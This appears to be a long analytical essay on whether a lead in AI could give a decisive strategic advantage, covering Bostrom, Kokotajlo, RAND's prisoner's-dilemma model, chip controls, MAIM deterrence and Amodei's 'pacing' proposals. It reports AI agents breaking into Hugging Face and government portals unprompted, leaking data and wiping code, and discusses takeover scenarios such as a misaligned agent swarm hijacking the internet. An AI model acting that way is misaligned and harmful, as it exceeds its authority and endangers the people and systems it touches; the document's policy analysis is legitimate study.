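In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an ordinary lead could be decisive. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he found that the leading project in earlier technological races was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week, a follower three months behind will not have started when the leader finishes, but if it lasts ten years, several projects will be going through it at once.

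Bostrom also thought that a follower could begin its takeoff before the leader finished and still end up far behind. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten doublings of an AI's research ability. The first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the whole takeoff lasts just under a year. When the leader finishes, a follower one month behind is still on its fourth doubling, and the leader's AI has more than 64 times the research ability of the follower's.

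A lag of months is realistic between countries but on the high side between companies. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack after 16 days. A lead that short would have given Anthropic a decisive advantage over OpenAI only if a takeoff had been extremely short or had accelerated very steeply.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's post, arguing that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Such a group also tends to sell or lease its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. By his estimate, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

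AI companies have grown a great deal since 2014. Christiano's team would have needed a 10,000-fold rise to reach the equivalent of $10 trillion a year. OpenAI, with a compute budget of $50 billion for 2026, would need a 200-fold rise. By the same argument, then, the required jump is still enormous, but it is 50 times smaller than it was.

Christiano accepted that a very fast rise in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed mainly about how likely such a rise was.

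### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress, and his correction

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead could become decisive even without a sudden jump. He imagined AI changing the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead in technology could probably have conquered the rest. If change were 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should.

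Leads of that size are fairly common, and Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. Nobody managed this during the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal from a whole economy. An AI company is a much smaller target, and its rivals might have only months to steal from it.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose each project discovers 100 ideas a year, and the leader has kept 300 to itself, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are worth less than four months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage falls from 30 years to three, but the leader's actual lead also falls, from three years to 0.3, so it still has only a tenth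 of the lead it needs.

How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo likens two projects that each make all their own progress to two identical cars entering a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. A leader keeps its lead in time only if it makes most of its own progress, which is close to what Yudkowsky argued in 2008.

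Measured lags give a little evidence about whether the acceleration is shared by all developers or limited to the leaders. If something that helped every developer had caused the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, the average lag of open-weight models should have shrunk, but it rose slightly. Followers therefore don't seem to have sped up automatically along with the leaders, though the averages are too rough, and the period too short, to conclude much more.

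Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of four months to three years, kept up through such a period, would probably be decisive. He also guesses that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, though he gives no calculation for that figure. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company could gain control of the American government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism improved by technology, and perhaps some less honest methods.

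The claim about 30-year leads is probably the weakest step, since it relies mostly on history from before nuclear weapons, and a lead that would have been decisive then may not be decisive against a nuclear power. North Korea is more than 30 years behind the United States in most military technology, yet its warheads make attacking it extremely dangerous.

### Aschenbrenner's months and years

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes a comparison with the Gulf War that implies a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He adds that "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself very rapidly.

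His own figures allow a rough check. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years by which the coalition was ahead of Iraq, while a one-year lead would equal ten years and a six-month lead five. For six months to equal 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual.

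Aschenbrenner has a different reason for thinking that months could be enough. In that time the leader might go from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the first superintelligent systems might be decisive before the leader had used them widely. He suggests that they could shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, or design biological weapons. Only hacking clearly fits into a lead of a few months, because somebody has to manufacture the drones and pathogens. His claim therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker could disable military networks, including nuclear command systems, without rehearsing on them.

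Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the acceleration. He thinks a two-year lead might allow this but a two-month lead would not. Under the strict test, a country that needs three months for conversion and six for a pause must be more than nine months ahead. If it needs two years for new weapons instead of three months, it must be more than 30 months ahead. No estimate of the current American lead over China is close to 30 months.

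He also doubts that the lead would survive without much better security. In 2024 he thought China could easily infiltrate American AI companies. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own acceleration from the same point, and it might finish first if it were less cautious. His claim about decisive leads therefore depends partly on the leader keeping its secrets.

### Rivals who are one step behind

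A superintelligent system might easily defeat any of today's armies, but its opponents will also have better AI by the time it exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that people who favour a race overlook this. They illustrate the point by imagining that AI advances through numbered capability levels. Supporters of a race seem to expect that some level will be decisive against anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no single step is decisive, and that for a decisive lead a country would need to be at, say, level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

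The length of the lead required depends on how quickly the levels follow one another. If each takes four months, a gap of 15 levels is a lead of five years. A country with a six-month lead would be 15 levels ahead only if it reached a new level every 12 days. So the objection is very strong against a lead of months at anything like today's pace, and much weaker if AI research becomes many times faster. The number 15 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true number.

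Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. If more compute and data bring diminishing returns, the leader has to work harder for each improvement, while followers can distil its models. Followers can also steal from the leader. On a common scale of five security levels, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and keeping out the best-funded state attackers takes level five. A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also sabotage the leader's data centers or fire missiles at them.

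One objection is that automated research could carry the leader through 15 levels before anyone had time to do these things. The two philosophers answer that a decisive advantage requires some person or group to remain in control of the AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to want such a takeoff, but it doesn't make the followers any safer, because if the leader lost control of an AI that could defeat every army, they would face the same AI.

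### Gains that rivals can see coming

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability and stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening retaliation. If the gain is gradual, they think other countries will build their own systems and keep up. If it becomes clear early on that one project will eventually be decisive, its rivals can attack or threaten it before then.

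They think a leader is unlikely to pull away slowly by keeping a small advantage for years, because the losing countries would see the result well in advance and gradual improvements tend to spread across borders. A country can also stay competitive without the best technology.

If rivals can use espionage to stay close to the leading project, they don't need to attack it. Otherwise, they may decide that an attack is their only chance. Katzke and Futerman think a leader would struggle to prevent both outcomes through secrecy, because rivals could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and staff.

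Rivals can see a data center much more easily than they can judge the model inside it. Outsiders know very little, for example, about what Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models can do. A rival may therefore wait too long for proof that a project will be decisive, or act on suspicion and attack one that was never going to be.

Governments have also held back from such attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. Attacking a nuclear power's data centers would be far more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect to keep a limited attack, such as a hack or a conventional missile strike, from becoming a nuclear war, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

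### What each side has to assume

| Argument | Lead that would be enough | Progress has to be | Followers have to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | An ordinary lag of months to years | Complete within about the length of the lag, or accelerating steeply | Fail to copy the leader during the takeoff |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | Four months to three years | Smooth, but 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution | Get little from the leader, and little more than the leader from public research |
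| Aschenbrenner | One to three years, perhaps months | At least ten times as fast as usual in military technology | Fail to steal the leader's models and methods |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Many capability levels | Smooth, with levels that take a long time compared with the lag | Copy, steal or sabotage |
| Katzke and Futerman | Whatever a sudden leap provides | Gradual enough for others to react | Build their own systems or interfere |

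Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "gradual". Kokotajlo means progress without sudden jumps, which could still be very fast. Katzke and Futerman mean progress slow enough for technology to spread and for governments to act. If AI brought 30 years of progress in one year without any single breakthrough, Kokotajlo would call it gradual and they would probably call it an extremely rapid leap.

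For a lead of months to be decisive, progress has to be fast, and most of it has to stay private so that rivals can't copy it. But a project that stays private by selling nothing has less money for the chips it needs to progress quickly. Automated research could remove this conflict if AI did nearly all the work inside one company and the company had enough money to put off selling. The leading companies still sell their models.

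The sceptics' premises are also less consistent than they seem. A government that believes it is safe one step behind has no reason to bomb a rival's data center. Theft and attack can each prevent a decisive lead, but a sceptic who relies on attack has accepted that the lead would otherwise have been decisive.

### Capacity and willingness

A country could have a decisive strategic advantage without using it successfully. Kokotajlo notes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage to set up a singleton, a single authority able to solve the world's major coordination problems. One reason is that a government would almost certainly refuse an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI that cared only about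 its expected gain might accept.

The American nuclear monopoly is the usual example of restraint. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), writes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, and that the United States could have won automatically. That overstates American power, since the United States had 13 bombs that July. American leaders never had to decide what to do with a decisive advantage, so their restraint tells us only a little about how whoever holds one in the future would behave.

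Mateusz gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have met visitors with violence. He suggests that even a gap this large may not let the stronger side impose its will without doing morally unacceptable harm. But India could certainly occupy the island by force. It just has no reason to do such harm, whereas a government that believed its survival was at stake might be willing to do much greater harm.

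A country with a decisive advantage would also have choices short of conquest. Amadori and colleagues describe how it could use threats or attacks to force every other country to stop developing advanced AI, which would make its lead permanent. Some people who expect such an advantage hope the leader would instead use it to negotiate limits on dangerous AI.

Alexander thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it immediately, because the advantage will disappear when others catch up. He adds that using it could mean a bloodless change of regime rather than a war. A country that expects to come second has a strong incentive to act before its rival gets superintelligence. It can't rely on the leading country's good intentions, because that country's next government may have different ones, and by then it may be too late to respond.

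## Strategies for leaders and followers

A country that expects to come second in AI can attack the leader, but it can also try to overtake it, put AI to use faster, or prepare to defend itself. The leader can speed up, hold its rivals back, or use part of its lead to work on safety. Which of these makes sense depends on whether a lead in one capability brings leads in others, how long leads last, and what the leader can do with them.

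### Racing to be first

The case for racing is that a lead in one AI capability spreads to others, lasts and brings power. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held a cautious version of this view. Semafor reported that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant.

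Most supporters of a race would reply that automated AI research could make a small lead both broad and permanent. We can test this claim as AI takes over more of the research. If followers fall more months behind the leader, the case for racing gets much stronger. If they speed up soon after the leader does, being first gains little more than a few months.

Racing on a mistaken belief could also do damage at home. In RAND's exercises, those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues say would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

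### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Two countries may both race even though both would prefer that neither did. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes when this happens. In its model, each country decides whether to accelerate or hold back without knowing what the other will do. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk.

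One country gets artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and receives a payoff of $A$. The other receives $B$, its gain from using the technology later. If both accelerate or both hold back, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability $x$, which is less than 50%. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by $c$, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

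Suppose the rival holds back. Accelerating then improves a country's chance of being first by $0.5 - x$, and each point of probability is worth more the further apart $A$ and $B$ are. Accelerating pays if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs $c$ whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. When the inequality holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate whatever they expect from each other and end up worse off than if both had held back. When the left side is smaller than $c$, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The countries then face a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to hold back or for both to race.

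The report gives no numerical example, so this one sets $c$ to 10 and $x$ to 25%. In the first column of results, both countries believe that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. In the second, they believe the values are 76 and 44. The average is 60 in both cases, so the columns differ only in how large the countries believe the first-mover advantage is.

| Choices | First is worth 100, second 20 | First is worth 76, second 44 |
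|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 58 for that country, 42 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 50 each |

In the first column, a country gains 10 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if neither did. In the second, a country loses 2 by accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to start. AI is equally dangerous in both columns, but the incentive to accelerate alone disappears when the gap between first and second place falls below 40.

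The outcome depends just as much on how much haste improves a country's odds of being first. If accelerating raised those odds only from 50% to 55%, the country's expected gain in the first column would be 4, less than the 10 it would lose by accelerating, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma. Parrack gives some reason to think that haste is less useful than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

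Real countries may disagree about all these numbers. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both countries accelerate than if only one does, and that a follower might gain more than the leader by learning from the leader's efforts. In that last case $B$ is larger than $A$, and neither country has a reason to accelerate.

### What verification can do

Even in a coordination game, a country that holds back takes a risk. In the second column of the table, it gains 2 if its rival also holds back and loses 8 if its rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure of its rival. By the model's payoffs, the confidence it needs is

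$$\frac{(0.5 - x)(A - B)}{c}$$

If the gap between first and second were 16 instead of 32, 40% confidence that its rival was holding back would be enough for a country to hold back too. Inspections can give a country the confidence it lacks. But in the first column the formula requires 200% confidence, which is impossible, so a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

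Verification can still help there if the countries make the choice repeatedly and can punish cheating, a case Abraham and colleagues also model. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other accelerating, and then both accelerate permanently. Leaving aside what they earn from AI before AGI arrives, an honest country expects a value of 60. A cheat expects 70 if AGI arrives before anyone notices, and 50 if it arrives later. A country therefore gains by cheating only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival notices. Inspectors who needed a month to catch a cheat would make an agreement much safer than inspectors who needed a year. The agreement also becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

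Much of the technology for such inspections doesn't exist yet. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One difficulty is that a data center that trains a forbidden model may look just like one that serves customers.

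### Denying rivals chips and model outputs

A leader can also try to stay ahead by slowing its followers down. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra argued for this before a Senate committee in December 2025. He said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under US control in the gap with China (Chhabra, 2025). In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering that lead.

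Anthropic also tries to keep rivals from getting its models' answers. In September 2025 it banned companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. If Anthropic's allegations about Alibaba are true, the ban did not keep determined followers out. The US government issued a memorandum on distillation in 2026.

Denying followers a resource works only if they can't replace it. The case for chip controls would be much weaker if Chinese factories produced enough good chips, or if Chinese developers stayed just as close to the leaders with a shrinking share of the world's compute. So far the developers have stayed just as close despite their shrinking share, although they might have been closer without the controls.

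Denying a follower the leader's technology can also give it more reason to race. In RAND's model, the second country's payoff comes from using that technology. If the follower in the milder example expects to be shut out, so that being second is worth 20 instead of 44, accelerating alone gains it 14 and loses it 10, which turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma for the follower. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, because it makes accelerating less effective. If accelerating improved the follower's chance of being first by 15 points instead of 25, it would gain only 8.4, less than the 10 it would lose, and the follower would again prefer to hold back. Controls may therefore calm a race if they really limit a rival's research, but may well intensify it if they mostly signal hostility.

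### Running a marathon

If models spread within months, a country may gain more by using AI widely than by inventing it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon". It proposes a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. This is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies.

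Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country has to subtract the damage AI does from its benefits. AI agents have already leaked confidential information and wiped companies' code. Jackson expects such accidents to become normal because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. A country that manages these accidents well could overtake one that adopted AI first.

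Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first starts now and loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. The second starts a year later but loses only 20. After four years both have gained 240 in total, and from then on the second is ahead. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in managing risk could be enough to overtake the leader, but it might take a long time. If the second country lost 35 a year instead of 20, it would take 13 years to catch up, assuming the first learned nothing from its accidents in that time.

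The marathon is a poor strategy if early gains compound. A country that invests its first year's income in chips may be too far ahead to catch by year four, as in the runs of Sytsma's economic model where gaps widen. The marathon would also be less necessary if AI drove its own spread. A country also can't pursue every strategy at full strength, because chips that run AI for hospitals and factories aren't available for research on the next model.

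### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their model is the Cold War, when some strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, even as those weapons change quickly.

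This strategy assumes that leads are hard to prevent but also hard to convert into domination. Suppose a rival is six months ahead and needs a year to turn an advance in AI into a weapon. A country that needs a year to build a defence after catching up will be exposed for six months. If it has done most of the work beforehand and needs only four months, its defence will be ready two months before the weapon.

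If rivals can see it, preparation also reduces the incentive to race, because a country that expects to survive being second has less to gain from being first. In RAND's model, this narrows the gap between $A$ and $B$, which can be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Hardening hospitals and power grids threatens nobody, whereas a faster AI project might.

But nobody can prepare for a weapon nobody has thought of, and a very rapid acceleration might leave no time to adapt. The strategy would look much worse if the best models kept breaking into networks whose owners had prepared well and had good AI of their own, and better if attacks with new models succeeded mostly against organisations that had been slow to install security patches.

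### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by using espionage and hacking to disrupt training runs and, if that failed, physically attack data centers. Since every country would expect this, none would make such a bid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an online essay, describes MAIM as one of three parts of their strategy. The others are to keep dangerous capabilities and advanced chips from spreading, and to stay competitive so that nobody else reaches superintelligence first.

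MAIM rests on the assumption that a lead in AI could be decisive but would grow slowly enough for rivals to notice and stop it. If leads are never decisive, nobody needs to risk a war over them. If a lead grows in only weeks, or through better software on chips that are already running, rivals may notice too late.

Rivals may also see a threat where there is none. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a project is about to become decisive, and a rival's intelligence service detects this 80% of the time but raises a false alarm in 10% of other years. It will raise a true alarm in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about seven alarms in ten will be false. The numbers are invented, but any service that looks for a rare event has this problem, and a leader that hides its work to prevent theft makes it worse.

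Cutting power to a rival's data center also risks escalation, because the rival government can't be sure the attack will stop there and may have nuclear weapons. The essay on promoting stability argues that great powers should rely on mutual restraint, resilience and assurance rather than threats of preventive war.

The incidents of 2026 add the danger that a state will mistake a break-in nobody ordered for sabotage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to Parrack, they also got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales. Australia is an American ally, but if such agents had entered a Chinese government network during a crisis, Chinese officials might have taken the break-in for the sabotage that MAIM had led them to expect.

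### Spending a lead on safety

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months by hijacking computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about such dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce them.

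Under what he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. In the first step, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like that of employees, to check this. Anthropic committed to that step alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

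In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls. He also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

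Leavy (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that an American lead of six to nine months is too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down too. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress, while a follower that keeps its own pace makes 12 months' worth and catches up.

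An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If half of a follower's progress depended on the leader's pace, the follower would make nine months of progress in that year instead of 12, and the leader would still be three months ahead. This is one reason why distillation's share of Chinese progress matters so much. If Chinese developers could do nearly as well without American models, pacing would end the American lead much sooner.

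Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind. He estimates that a leading American developer's compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese competitor's when their AI is equally good, so it could work at just over half speed and still keep up. The argument's weakness is that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones working at full speed, presumably by copying a lot, so they would probably catch up during a slowdown. But they would find it hard to get far ahead, because they would have less left to copy and fewer chips.

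Parrack also proposes slowing research while American companies keep deploying AI. The United States could then still run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Companies could use the slowdown to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise suddenly erase the lead. All of this would be much less reassuring if export controls failed.

Even a leader that can safely slow down may not get an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China if it refuses a mutual deal. RAND's model suggests that being second is not by itself a reason to refuse, because a country that expects to come second even if it accelerates gives up nothing by holding back and avoids the shared danger. China does have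 reason to refuse if it thinks it could overtake the United States, or if it cares more about its rank than its absolute gains.

Companies have the same conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leader gains from rules that hold everyone at the same speed. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favourably, though by Karpf's account their companies are behind Anthropic, so the leader's self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

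Others hope to combine a longer lead with more caution. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to gain more leverage and more time to manage risks. This works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety instead of using it all to release better models.

### What governments did in 2026

The US government mostly combined racing with efforts to deny rivals the same capabilities, but it also restrained its own companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a licensing system in practice, although the administration had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order shows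 that a company's lead depends partly on its government's decisions.

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is close to what Karpf had warned against two weeks earlier.

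The United States and China took a small step towards the communication that RAND's model calls for. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could help a government explain that an attack came from a runaway agent, but it can't show whether either country is secretly accelerating its AI development.

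In 2025 China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. During the Washington visit Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If the two leaders believe their public statements, they disagree about $c$, the cost of racing, and a country that thinks this cost is low will accelerate for a smaller prize.

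On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. In an AI race, the independent checks would matter most, because a country can promise human control and still speed up its AI development.
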